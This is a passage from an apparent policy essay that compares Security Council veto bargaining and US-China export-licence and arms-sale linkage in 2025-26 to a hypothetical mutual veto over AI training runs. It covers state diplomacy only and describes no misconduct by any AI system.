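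The veto did not make Macedonia cut ties with Taiwan. Its ambassador to the UN called relations with Taiwan "strong and steadfast", and its prime minister seemed pleased that NATO troops might replace the UN ones. But most of Taiwan's money did not arrive. According to the Macedonian foreign ministry, Taiwan had given $6.4 million in direct aid by mid-2000 and had made no direct investment. Taiwan disputed these figures and said it had sent $12 million to Macedonia's central bank and invested $80 million through other channels.

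In February 2001 ethnic Albanian rebels took up arms in Macedonia, and in May a government of national unity took office. A party that had opposed the agreement with Taiwan from the start took over the foreign ministry. Macedonia resumed relations with China on 18 June, and Taiwan ended projects it valued at $140 million. According to the Taipei Times (2001), Taiwan's foreign ministry said Macedonia wanted a permanent member of the Security Council to back it in its civil war. Tubilewicz agrees that Macedonia needed China's support in case it had to ask for UN or NATO peacekeepers, but gives as much weight to Taiwan's disappointing aid and to Macedonia's domestic politics. China got what it wanted nearly 28 months after the veto, and only partly because of its seat on the Council.

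### Bosnia, 2002

In May 2002 the United States announced that it would oppose the renewal of every peacekeeping mission unless the Council gave American personnel immunity from the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, was to come into being on 1 July. The United States had not joined it and feared that it might bring politically motivated cases against American peacekeepers. This account comes from *Compilation of documents on SC Res 1422 . 1487* (2016) by the Coalition for the ICC, a network of groups that supported the court.

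The first mission to come up for renewal was in East Timor. The United States allowed the renewal on the understanding that the Council would address US concerns before 1 July. The next was the UN mission in Bosnia, which was training and supervising the local police and was due to hand over to a European Union mission at the end of the year. The Council extended its mandate from 21 June to 30 June to leave time for talks. When the talks failed, the United States vetoed a renewal to the end of December. Thirteen members voted for the renewal and Bulgaria abstained.

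John Negroponte, the American ambassador, told the Council that the United States was reluctant to block the mission and would keep supporting the Bosnians. According to the meeting record (United Nations, 2002), he argued that America's global responsibilities made its personnel a special target, and that the United States would not let a court whose authority it did not accept second-guess its decisions. Secretary-General Kofi Annan said the mandate had ended for reasons unrelated to the mission's work. The French ambassador said the mission included only 46 Americans, all unarmed police, and that the United States could simply have withdrawn them. He added that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia already had power to try crimes committed in Bosnia and had never caused the United States any trouble.

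The American demand was more closely related to the vote than China's had been, since a government that sends peacekeepers on dangerous missions may reasonably ask who can put them on trial. But the United States wanted a general rule, which Bosnia had no power to grant, and chose the Bosnia vote because the date was convenient. It was pressing the other members of the Council, several of which had joined the International Criminal Court and wanted to keep both the court and the peacekeeping missions.

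Less than two hours after the meeting began, the Council, with American support, kept the mission open by extending its mandate by three days. On 3 July it added another twelve days. On 12 July it met at 6.11 in the evening and unanimously passed resolution 1422, which asked the court, for twelve months, not to pursue peacekeepers from states outside the treaty. It met again at 6.15 and took one minute to renew the Bosnia mission to the end of the year.

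Canada, Brazil, New Zealand and South Africa protested that the Council had no right to change the meaning of a treaty. The court's founding statute does allow the Council to ask for a twelve-month delay, but as ASIL's *U.S. Drops Plan to Exempt G.I.'s from U.N. Court* explains, it is doubtful whether that covers a blanket request made before anyone has a case in mind. The United States had wanted immunity but got a temporary exemption. The Council said it intended to renew the exemption every July for as long as necessary, but each renewal would need a new vote.

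In June 2003 the Council renewed the exemption, with only France, Germany and Syria withholding their support. In May 2004 the United States sought an early vote on a third year, according to Human Rights Watch (2004), but then postponed it to work on a resolution about Iraq. One diplomat told Fox News that the exemption would probably have passed if the Council had voted immediately. During the delay, anger grew over American soldiers' abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and Annan spoke out strongly against another year of immunity. The United States offered to make this renewal the last, but it still had only five firm votes of the nine it needed. It gave up on 23 June, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ends Bid to Exempt Troops From Global Court* reported, and the exemption lapsed a week later.

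By then the expiry date put the United States at a disadvantage. It could veto the renewal of a mission, but it couldn't use its veto to get nine votes for a resolution of its own. It could have threatened more missions, and a State Department spokesman hinted that it might. It held back partly because about 90 countries had signed agreements with it promising not to hand Americans over to the court. RFE/RL (2004) reported that these agreements had made the exemption easier to give up. The United States did withdraw some of its peacekeepers that summer, as France had suggested two years before.

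### Why some demands succeeded

| Mission | What the vetoing state wanted | What it got | How long it took | Cost in reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | A smaller force; diplomats saw anger over Taiwan behind this | 1,200 UN soldiers instead of 1,900 | Days | Mild complaints from Canada, Britain and Germany |
| Guatemala | An end to support for Taiwan at the UN | Reportedly, what it wanted | 10 days | Hostile press and talk of raising Taiwan's status again |
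| Macedonia | An end to relations with Taiwan | Nothing at first, then what it wanted | Nearly 28 months | Open disbelief and calls to reform the veto |
| Bosnia | Immunity for American peacekeepers | A one-year exemption, renewed once | 12 days from the veto | Protests from friendly states, and growing resistance to renewal |

China succeeded quickly in Guatemala, where it asked for little. Guatemala had a lot to lose without China's consent, because its ceasefire formally depended on the observers. Macedonia thought it had much less to lose, since NATO might provide troops instead. It also had more to give up, because it expected over a billion dollars from Taiwan. By 2001 most of that money had not come and Macedonia was fighting a rebellion, so it had less to give up and more to lose without China's consent.

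Haiti had a better alternative than Guatemala because Canada was ready to pay. If a rival blocked a country's AI training run, the country might look for similar help from an ally with spare compute. The ally couldn't help if a treaty covered both countries, or if its chips needed the rival's signature wherever they were.

China's experience in Macedonia also shows that carrying out a threat can end the leverage it provided. Before the vote, China could offer to save the mission if Macedonia changed course. Once the soldiers had left, it had nothing to offer until Macedonia needed the Council again. The United States avoided this in Bosnia by agreeing to short extensions. These let the mission continue during the talks, but the United States could still threaten to end it because each extension needed American consent. An AI agreement might likewise let training continue for a few weeks while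 governments negotiate. Such extensions would protect the training state much better if they were automatic, because a rival that had to approve each one could refuse whenever it wanted.

Short mandates gave the vetoing states more opportunities to block a renewal. If the Council had renewed the Macedonia mission for a full year in July 1998, China could not have ended it the following February without a new resolution, which would have needed nine votes and no veto from the other four permanent members. China could still have punished Macedonia in other ways, but the troops would have stayed through the war in Kosovo that spring. A training state whose licences lasted only three months would likewise risk a veto at each renewal.

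These disputes may have been easier to settle than one over AI training would be, because neither China nor the United States stood to gain much from the end of a peacekeeping mission. The United States wanted the police in Bosnia to continue their work, and China had nothing against a ceasefire in Guatemala. A state that vetoed its rival's training run might be happy for the run never to happen, because it could use the time to catch up. It could therefore wait longer and ask for more.

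When China or the United States cast its veto in the Council, thirteen or fourteen other governments had to take a public position, and several criticised the vetoing country directly. In an AI agreement between two powers, the only other member would be the country asking for consent, and third countries would probably dismiss its complaints as self-interested.

### Vetoes that nobody had to cast

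Vetoes like the three over Guatemala, Macedonia and Bosnia are rare. The permanent members cast more than 200 vetoes between 1946 and 2002, and most were about the conflict under discussion. Some others were also used as leverage, notably those on the admission of new UN members between 1946 and 1955. China had repeatedly supported the Macedonia mission before the quarrel over Taiwan.

The government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971, and Tubilewicz counts the Macedonia veto as its fourth. Two of those four vetoes were aimed at countries with ties to Taiwan. (Winfield counts five, probably by including one that Taiwan's government cast while it held the seat.) A state that almost never uses its veto may still be willing to use it over the issue it cares about most.

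A count of vetoes also misses every successful threat. The Haiti vote in 1996 was officially fifteen in favour and none against, and the speeches alone give the impression that the dispute was about money. Tubilewicz writes that China twice threatened to veto troops for Haiti, and that as a result the Council changed the mission's name and the United States and Canada paid for soldiers. In December 1996 the Secretary-General asked for the mission to continue until the end of June 1997, but the Council extended it only to 31 May (United Nations, *Security Council Extends Haiti Mission Until 31 May 1997*, 1996). Haq attributes the short extension to another Chinese threat, which the vote record again does not show.

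South Africa broke off relations with Taiwan in late 1996. According to Haq, UN sources believed that one reason was to avoid a Chinese veto of Salim Ahmed Salim, the Tanzanian diplomat whom South Africa might support for Secretary-General. France had also threatened to veto Salim, and he did not run. If the sources were right, the prospect of a Chinese veto helped China win a large concession without a vote. But the sources were unnamed officials guessing at another government's motives. Diplomats in the 1990s were also quick to attribute China's actions at the UN to its dispute with Taiwan, and they may have overlooked ordinary objections to the cost of a mission.

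The number of such threats is therefore unknown, but it is probably much larger than the number of vetoes. Threats would be just as hard to count under an AI agreement. A company might drop plans for a training run because officials had privately told it that the rival would veto it, and the official record would show only that the rival had approved every application it received.

### What a vote is worth

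Better evidence that votes can be bought comes from the Council's ten temporary members, which have no veto. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the foreign aid each developing country received while it was on the Council with what it received at other times, allowing for changes in aid that affected all countries in a given year. From 1946 to 2001, American aid to a country rose by an average of 59 per cent when it had a seat. Aid from UN agencies rose by 8 per cent, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

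The average combines very different results for quiet and busy years. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. In the quietest years, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest, they got nearly 170 per cent more American aid and 53 per cent more UN aid. Members thus got more aid when the United States had more at stake in their votes, as one would expect if the aid was payment for them.

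The timing of the aid makes two more innocent explanations unlikely: that a seat draws attention to a poor country's needs, or that a country that is becoming more influential wins both a seat and more aid. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council. It rose in the year of the election, stayed up for the two years of service and then fell back almost at once. If the country had won lasting attention or influence, the extra aid would have continued. Countries also could not choose to serve in a crisis year, because they start campaigning for a seat years in advance. The size of the effect is less certain. Allowing for each country's income removes more than a quarter of the observations and lowers the estimate for the busiest years to about 110 per cent.

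*Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a working paper with voting data from 1960 to 2015, examines how the members voted, which Kuziemko and Werker did not. It argues that the United States rewards friendly governments with its own aid, but uses loans from the International Monetary Fund to reward governments that American voters distrust. The loans are harder for those voters to see. A concession made in return for approving an AI training run could be just as well hidden, for example in the terms of a loan or a trade agreement that never mentions AI.

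These are also prices for votes that rarely decide anything. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation of each member's formal power, which takes every order in which members could join in support of a resolution and counts how often each member's vote is the one that makes it pass. By this measure, each permanent member has 19.6 per cent of the power and each temporary member less than 0.2 per cent. In a body of two states that must both agree, each would have 50 per cent. An AI rival's consent should therefore be worth far more than a temporary member's vote, although the United States was probably paying partly for the appearance of wide international support, which a rival's signature on a training licence would not provide.

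## AI chip licences, rare earths and Taiwan arms sales, 2025 to 2026

The US and Chinese governments each already control exports that matter to the other's AI industry. American companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies need one from their own government to export certain rare earths, metals used in electronics, cars and weapons. In 2025 the two governments bargained over both kinds of licence in the same talks. In 2026 President Trump described US approval of arms sales to Taiwan as a negotiating chip too.

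Neither the United States nor China can use export controls to forbid a training run on chips the other already has. But these two governments would also hold the training veto, and one of the controlled goods is compute, so this record is more relevant than a vote on peacekeepers.

### Chips for magnets

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, with much less computing power than the chips it sold elsewhere, to stay within earlier American limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell even this chip there. The government said this was because the H20 "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", and that the requirement would last indefinitely.

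On 4 April, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China had introduced its own licence requirement for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. China's commerce ministry also cited national security, and it applied the rule to every country. Exports were still allowed, but officials could take as long as they liked over an application, and a buyer who received nothing could not prove that the delay was deliberate. In May Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

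The two governments met in Geneva in May and agreed to cut their tariffs for ninety days. Within weeks each accused the other of breaking the agreement. American officials complained that rare-earth licences were arriving too slowly, and the United States began withholding chip-design software and jet engine parts. After a second round of talks in London in June, the United States said it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to rare earths.

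Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that month that the agreement was not a "quid pro quo". When a member asked whether the government planned to relax its controls on advanced chips, he said it had done the opposite and cited the new H20 control as an example. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences. Bessent then called the control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*. When an interviewer asked again about a quid pro quo, he used the word "mosaic" instead and added, "They had things we wanted. We have things they wanted."

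Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, told Reuters in a story carried by Malay Mail, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, also said the H20 decision was part of the overall trade negotiation.

These statements show that the government used the control in bargaining, but not that it imposed the control for that purpose. It may have worried about a Chinese supercomputer in April and decided by July that magnets mattered more. The officials also had a reason to exaggerate the bargain, since an administration accused of giving in to a company would rather say that it had won something from China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days before the reversal, and the company expected the control to cost it $15 billion in sales.

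Bessent also argued that Huawei and other Chinese companies already made an equivalent chip, so a ban would only hurt Nvidia. Sacks called the H20 "heavily deprecated". If they were right, the control had done little for American security. But John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said the H20 had played a significant part in the rise of DeepSeek and similar companies. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at a Washington advisory firm, told Reuters that a million H20s could let China significantly narrow the American lead in AI, or even overtake the United States.

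People disagreed about the H20 chip even though specialists could measure its performance. A safety objection to a rival's training run would be a forecast, which a government could revise in return for better tariff terms.

Trading away a security control also makes the next one less believable. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said that China had tried for more than forty years to make such controls part of trade bargaining, and that it had "finally succeeded". He asked why American allies should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China if the United States would trade such restrictions away. In an AI agreement, a state that had once traded away a safety objection would find it hard to convince others that a later one was real. This may somewhat discourage a government from making such trades if it expects to have real objections later.

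Both licences made hold-up possible because businesses had already made investments that depended on the trade. Carmakers had designed their motors around magnets available in quantity only from China. Nvidia had made H20s for a single market and took a $4.5 billion charge when it could not ship them. But that loss fell on an American company. When a state withholds an export, its own exporters lose the sale and soon lobby for a settlement, as Huang did. It would face no such pressure if it vetoed a rival's training run.

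### What happened when China stopped buying

In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and settled for 15. The payment did nothing to reduce the supercomputer risk. Critics doubted that it was legal, since American law forbids charging a fee for an export licence and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government was extracting money from its own companies. A training state's government could do the same to a developer that needed its help to get a rival's consent.

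Little of the money came, because China discouraged the purchases. On 31 July its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about supposed security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Over the following weeks officials pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips instead. In September the regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to late October.

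The Chinese companies had wanted the chips. In July two sources told Reuters that Chinese firms were scrambling to place orders and that ByteDance and Tencent were preparing applications, though ByteDance denied it. Hawaii's planters had pressed their king to accept the American terms, but the Chinese government overruled its companies. It accepted slower progress in AI for a few years, probably to make the companies help build a domestic chip industry.

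The American licence then lost most of its value as leverage, because China had decided it could do without H20s. It had Huawei's chips, a stock of Nvidia chips from earlier years, and data centres abroad that its companies could rent. China may also have refused the H20s to bargain for something better. If so, it worked, because in December the United States offered a more powerful chip.

A veto over training would be harder to escape by switching suppliers. If the agreement covered every large cluster, replacing Nvidia chips with Huawei's would make no difference, and the training state would have to break the agreement openly or find methods that needed less compute. The H20 case suggests that a state might start building chips outside the system before it signed, or as soon as its rival first tied consent to another dispute. The United States reacted similarly to the magnet shortage.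 In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

### The October escalation and a truce with an end date

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by one already on its lists, which added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China responded on 9 October with much wider rare-earth rules. These added five metals to its controls and would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made outside China if they contained even small amounts of Chinese material. Chinese officials would decide case by case on exports for the most advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. A chip made in Taiwan for an American data centre could therefore have depended partly on a licence from Beijing.

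Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October he and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period and lowered a tariff. China kept its April licensing rule in force but promised to grant permits more freely.

Both governments had suspended their new rules without repealing them, so the dispute would resume in November 2026 unless they extended the truce. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Bessent said this would give them "more time to see what we can do" on economic matters, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The extension left tariffs, rare-earth supplies and technology restrictions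 for the next round of talks. In late November, observers expected another extension to wait until Trump and Xi met at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

This arrangement burdens companies because they have to plan around a date two months away, as a developer with a short training licence would. But the United States and China both had something to lose if the truce ended, whereas the expiry of a training licence may harm only the training state.

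China has also kept its promises in instalments. By September it was on course to buy the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised, but it was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods, and American officials said that rare-earth deliveries were falling short. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that rare-earth shipments in November were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said the Chinese had "learned their lesson" and would keep a promise step by step. China can then withdraw the part it has not yet delivered if Washington becomes tougher.

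A state with a training veto could do the same by approving small runs quickly and delaying large ones, or by approving a run for one month at a time.

### The H200 and rented chips

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if a quarter of the revenue went to the US government. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best, but it was several times as powerful as the H20 and much better suited to training. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for considering applications case by case, with limits on quantity and checks on buyers.

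Chinese buyers of the H200 needed their own government's permission as well as an American licence. In January, Chinese customs officers were reportedly told that the chip could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy it only where they had no alternative. The government later reportedly allowed a few large companies to import a first batch. Because China might leave a licence unused, the United States could no longer demand much in return for granting one.

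Chinese companies could still rent American chips in Malaysia or other countries, where export controls on the hardware did not reach them, and train models over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify their end users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) notes that Trump left the same day for Asia, where he would meet Xi.

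Washington tightened a chip control three days before a summit, despite Chinese threats to retaliate against such measures. This suggests that it does not now treat every chip control as something to trade. But it may have delayed restricting Nvidia exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities are investigating over the suspected diversion of chips to China, for the sake of good relations. Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was slow to impose the restrictions, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," Trump said, adding that he understood both sides.

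The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account in a joint statement. They said that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that Justice had then taken the lead in a criminal inquiry. Such an investigation can be slow for ordinary reasons. But if Trump's guess was right, China influenced how the United States enforced its own rules without making a demand. Similarly, a government that feared losing a rival's consent to a training run could change its decisions on unrelated issues without the rival making a threat.

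### Weapons for Taiwan

China opposes all American arms sales to Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires the US government to make available the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself. In 1982 President Reagan assured Taiwan that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about such sales, but Congress never wrote this assurance into law.

In December 2025 the Trump administration approved a record arms package for Taiwan, worth about $11 billion, and China held live-fire drills around the island. Taiwan then wanted another package, worth about $14 billion. It includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and an all-round radar, all for a new air defence network called the T-Dome, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). In May 2026 Taiwan's parliament passed a $25 billion defence bill that is expected to pay for them.

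Once the administration formally notifies Congress of an arms sale to Taiwan, the sale can go ahead by default unless Congress passes a resolution against it within thirty days. Congress had informally cleared the $14 billion package in January 2026, but no deadline obliges the president to send the formal notification, and the thirty days don't begin until he does. A time limit on approving AI training would have the same weakness if the vetoing state could decide when an application was complete.

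Trump explained the delay after visiting Beijing in May, where Xi warned him of "clashes and even conflicts" if the two countries mishandled Taiwan. He told Fox News, "I'm holding that in abeyance and it depends on China," according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). He did not say what he wanted in return, though he had been urging China to buy more American goods and help put pressure on Iran.

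Other officials have avoided making the connection. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that the package was under review and that "paused" was the wrong word, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan arms sale under review, not ‘paused’* (2026). In August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in Congress, said that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales and that he expected Trump to submit the package soon (Focus Taiwan, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*, 2026), but Trump did not submit it.

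In September Beijing reportedly warned that approving the package would mean cancelling a summit between the two leaders. Xi came to Washington later that month while the package was still on hold. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought the administration might keep waiting, because the leaders were due to meet twice more before the end of the year. With four meetings in one year, an approval at almost any time could disrupt the next one.

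David Perdue, the American ambassador in Beijing, denied that the United States was withholding weapons from Taiwan to please Xi, but said that Trump and Xi kept discussing future sales. According to *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (Finley, 2026), Perdue recalled that Trump had defended the sales as ordinary business and had once asked Xi whether he would like to buy some weapons himself.

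In October an American official said the chances of splitting the package into smaller parts had "gone way up". ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) reported that the package was still stalled in mid-November, and the Shenzhen summit that week brought no announcement of its release. Work on the $11 billion package continued, and Taiwan received five long-delayed F-16 fighters in October and November.

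The administration officially says that the war with Iran has used up weapons American forces need. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence expert, agrees that supply is the main difficulty. He says that American factories cannot make enough of the missiles quickly, and Taiwan was already waiting for almost $30 billion of weapons it had ordered. A shortage explains late deliveries better than it explains why the administration has not notified Congress, since notification does not reduce American stocks and delivery would follow years later. Trump's own account, that China is the reason, seems more likely to explain the lack of notification, though both could be true.

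Approving the arms package in January would have continued a policy that China already disliked, but by November it would have looked like the end of a concession. Glaser and Munk (2026), in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, argue that China takes the hold as proof that it has a say over the timing of sales, if not a veto. They expect Beijing to be angrier the longer the United States waits to lift the hold, so they recommend starting soon with a small part of the package. They also count three earlier interruptions since 2005, often caused by worries about cooperation with Beijing, so Trump's hold is unusual mainly because he has described it so openly as leverage.

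By late November neither government had announced a Chinese concession in return for the delay, so it is unclear whether the leverage has won anything. China, meanwhile, had kept the weapons from Taiwan for most of a year and could hope to do so for longer. The option of approving the sale gave Trump little leverage if he was afraid to use it, and approval might have ended a truce and a series of summits that he valued.

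The bargain harms Taiwan, which is not a party to it. ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reports that Taiwan's defence minister said in September that American arms sales were unchanged, but a government that depends on the United States could hardly say otherwise. If China held a veto over an American training run, it could easily ask the president to withhold an arms package like this one. The president would only have to leave a notification unsent, and could cite a shortage of missiles as the reason.

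### Whether the bargaining kept the peace

There is a reasonable case for what the two governments did. In the spring of 2025 they had raised tariffs on each other above 100 per cent, and factories were running out of parts. Each had something the other badly needed, so they could make exchanges that tariffs alone would not have allowed. The resulting truce was still in force more than a year after Busan, having lasted through new American chip rules and an $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan. The two presidents met three times in 2026, began a dialogue on AI, and set up a Board of Trade that first met on 13 November, as Ng reported.

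Some close observers of the relationship think this is about as much as anyone could expect. Even Rogers Pay, of the consultancy Trivium China, called the lack of movement in Shenzhen "a significant step" given the political pressure in Washington. Shen said the next meeting would be about stability, "and that's enough". A government that refused on principle to link chip controls to magnet supplies might have kept its controls intact but had a much worse year.

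But the licences had helped cause the crisis that the bargaining then settled. China's restrictions in April brought it relief from American controls in June and H20 licences in July. In October it tried much wider restrictions, perhaps because it had concluded from the summer that restrictions worked, although the American ownership rule had also provoked it. Kuo thinks the summits have served Xi's aim of dragging matters out. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Reuters that China had gained on Taiwan and on technology, and that strategically the United States had "gained nothing".

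Any stability seems to rest on each side's ability to hurt the other quickly. Washington could answer a shortage of magnets by withholding software and engine parts, and Beijing could answer a new chip rule by slowing its magnet licences. Mutual training vetoes might work similarly if both states had frontier runs waiting for approval. If only one did, that state would have to retaliate by other means, and a dispute over a training run could quickly become one over chips, magnets or Taiwan.

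## UN membership, 1946 to 1955

The simplest way to try to stop a government from trading its consent for concessions in other disputes is to list the only reasons for which it may refuse. An AI agreement might, for example, let a state reject a rival's training run only if the developer's safeguards are inadequate. The UN Charter has listed the conditions for admitting new members since 1945, and in 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that members could not add their own. Governments still bargained over admissions, and in December 1955 sixteen countries joined in a single deal.

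### Five conditions and a deadlock

Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to all "peace-loving States" that accept the Charter's obligations and, in the UN's judgment, are able and willing to carry them out. The Security Council must first recommend an applicant, and the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, then decides. In those years the Council had eleven members, and a recommendation needed seven votes in favour, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. Since an applicant could not join without a recommendation, one permanent member could keep it out indefinitely.

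Nine countries joined between 1946 and 1950, and then none until December 1955. The United States and its allies would not support Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary or Romania, whose governments they regarded as Soviet puppets. Without their support, these countries could not get the seven Security Council votes they needed, so no Western veto was necessary. The Soviet Union was outnumbered, so it used its veto to block candidates friendly to the West.

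In 1947 the Security Council disagreed over admitting five countries that had fought alongside Germany in the war. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Krylov* (1948), by the Soviet judge on the UN's court, recounts that most of the Council wanted to admit Italy and Finland but not Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The Soviet Union withheld its votes for Italy and Finland because it was not sure the other three would be admitted. It argued that the victors had promised in the peace treaties to support all five.

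His Yugoslav colleague Zoričič, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Zoričič* (1948), calls this the only case in which a member openly made its vote conditional. The United States had proposed admitting eight applicants together in 1946, but it set no condition, and at that point the Soviet Union was the one insisting that each be judged separately.

Other governments gave reasons that could pass for an application of Article 4. The Soviet Union said Ireland and Portugal were not peace-loving because they had stayed out of the war against Nazi Germany, and added that they had no diplomatic relations with Moscow. Afghanistan voted against Pakistan in the Assembly because of a frontier dispute, then dropped its opposition three weeks later, when the two countries were about to settle it through diplomacy. Krylov thought Article 4 could justify all of these positions. Afghanistan had no veto, but a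 permanent member could have used the same argument to demand a new border.

While they waited, the applicants went without the prestige of membership and a vote in the General Assembly. They had made no investments that depended on joining, so this was issue linkage rather than hold-up. The case is useful mainly as a test of whether a rule limiting the grounds on which members may vote can keep unrelated demands out of the decision.

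### The opinion of 28 May 1948

In November 1947 the Assembly asked for legal advice on whether a member could make its consent to an admission depend on conditions that Article 4 does not mention. In particular, it asked whether a member that accepted an applicant as qualified could still refuse to vote for it unless other states were admitted at the same time. On the same day the Assembly urged the permanent members to consult and reach agreement on the stalled applications. Zoričič took this to be a request for a political bargain.

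In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the International Court of Justice answered no to both parts of the question by nine votes to six. It relied mostly on the wording of Article 4, and read the article's five conditions (being a state, being peace-loving, accepting the Charter's obligations, being able to carry them out, and being willing to do so) as sufficient as well as necessary. It reasoned that if members could add their own conditions, the list would lose its significance and members would have a practically unlimited power to refuse applicants. The court also found that the Council's political character did not free it from the Charter's limits.

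The judges thought that requiring other states to be admitted too was plainly a new condition, because it had nothing to do with the applicant. They concluded that members must consider each application separately and on its own merits.

The opinion left members wide discretion. They could take account of anything they could connect with the five conditions "reasonably and in good faith", and the judges described those conditions as "very wide and very elastic". The court also confined its answer to what members said about their votes, since the reasons in a voter's mind were "subject to no control". A government that called Italy qualified but refused to admit it without Romania was breaking the rule. If it wanted the same trade but called Italy unfit, it might also be breaking the rule, but nobody could prove it.

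The opinion was advisory and dealt with the question in the abstract, so it did not find that any government had done wrong. Some members soon disputed that it had a majority, because two of the nine judges who supported it had written separate opinions. Later in 1948, a speaker in a United Nations committee pointed out that both had given substantially the same answers as the other seven.

### The judges who thought votes could not be policed

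Four of the six dissenters, from France, Poland, Britain and Canada, wrote together. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, Sir Arnold McNair and Read*, Basdevant, Winiarski and colleagues (1948) argued that the five conditions were a minimum. They read Article 4's statement that membership "is open" to qualified states as permissive, and noted that the article leaves the decision to two political bodies whose job is to look at a question from every side. They also cited a report from the 1945 conference that drafted the Charter, according to which members could take "considerations of all kinds" into account. They concluded that a member acting in good faith could refuse a qualified state for political reasons, including a wish to see others admitted with it.

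They found it strange to let a member base its vote on a consideration but forbid it to mention that consideration in debate. They wrote that nobody could discover the hidden reasons for a vote, and that there was "no legal machinery for rectifying a vote" that broke the Charter. They still believed that law governed voting, and thought separating the vote from the debate would undermine good faith.

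Zoričič pointed out that members did not have to give any reasons for their votes. He argued that a law forbidding them to state political reasons would "encourage hypocrisy and mental reservations", and Krylov expected the same.

The majority had a strong textual case, since a list of conditions does little if each voter can add to it. The dissenters were more realistic about how governments would behave. An open demand is also useful because the other side learns what would settle the matter. In 1997 China said it was blocking the Guatemala observers over Taiwan, and ten days later the two governments had a deal. If a rule punishes only open demands, a government has a reason to invent a safety objection, which its rival can't meet by offering a concession or improving its safeguards.

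The Assembly next looked for a way around the veto. In November 1949 it asked the International Court of Justice whether it could admit a state without a recommendation from the Council. The court answered in *Competence of the General Assembly for the Admission of New Members* (1950) that it could not.

### The package of December 1955

By 1955 most governments wanted the deadlock to end on almost any terms. Canada and 27 other countries proposed that the Council consider all eighteen applicants "about which no problem of unification arises", a phrase that left out divided Korea and Vietnam. Cuba proposed amendments referring to Article 4 and the court's opinion, but no more than seven members supported any of them, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1955. Australia's representative admitted that the plan rested on political necessity rather than principle, and said his country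 did not willingly accept the sacrifice of Article 4. The Assembly passed the plan by 52 votes to 2.

The main obstacle was Mongolia, which the Republic of China regarded as a Soviet creation. The Republic of China had governed only Taiwan and some smaller islands since 1949, but it still held China's permanent seat. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China* records that President Chiang Kai-shek told the American ambassador he would use every legal means, including the veto, to keep Mongolia out.

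Chiang's position at the UN was weak because many members thought the Communist government in Beijing should have his seat. In the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned him that a veto that kept out thirteen qualified countries would have consequences "of the utmost seriousness" for that seat.

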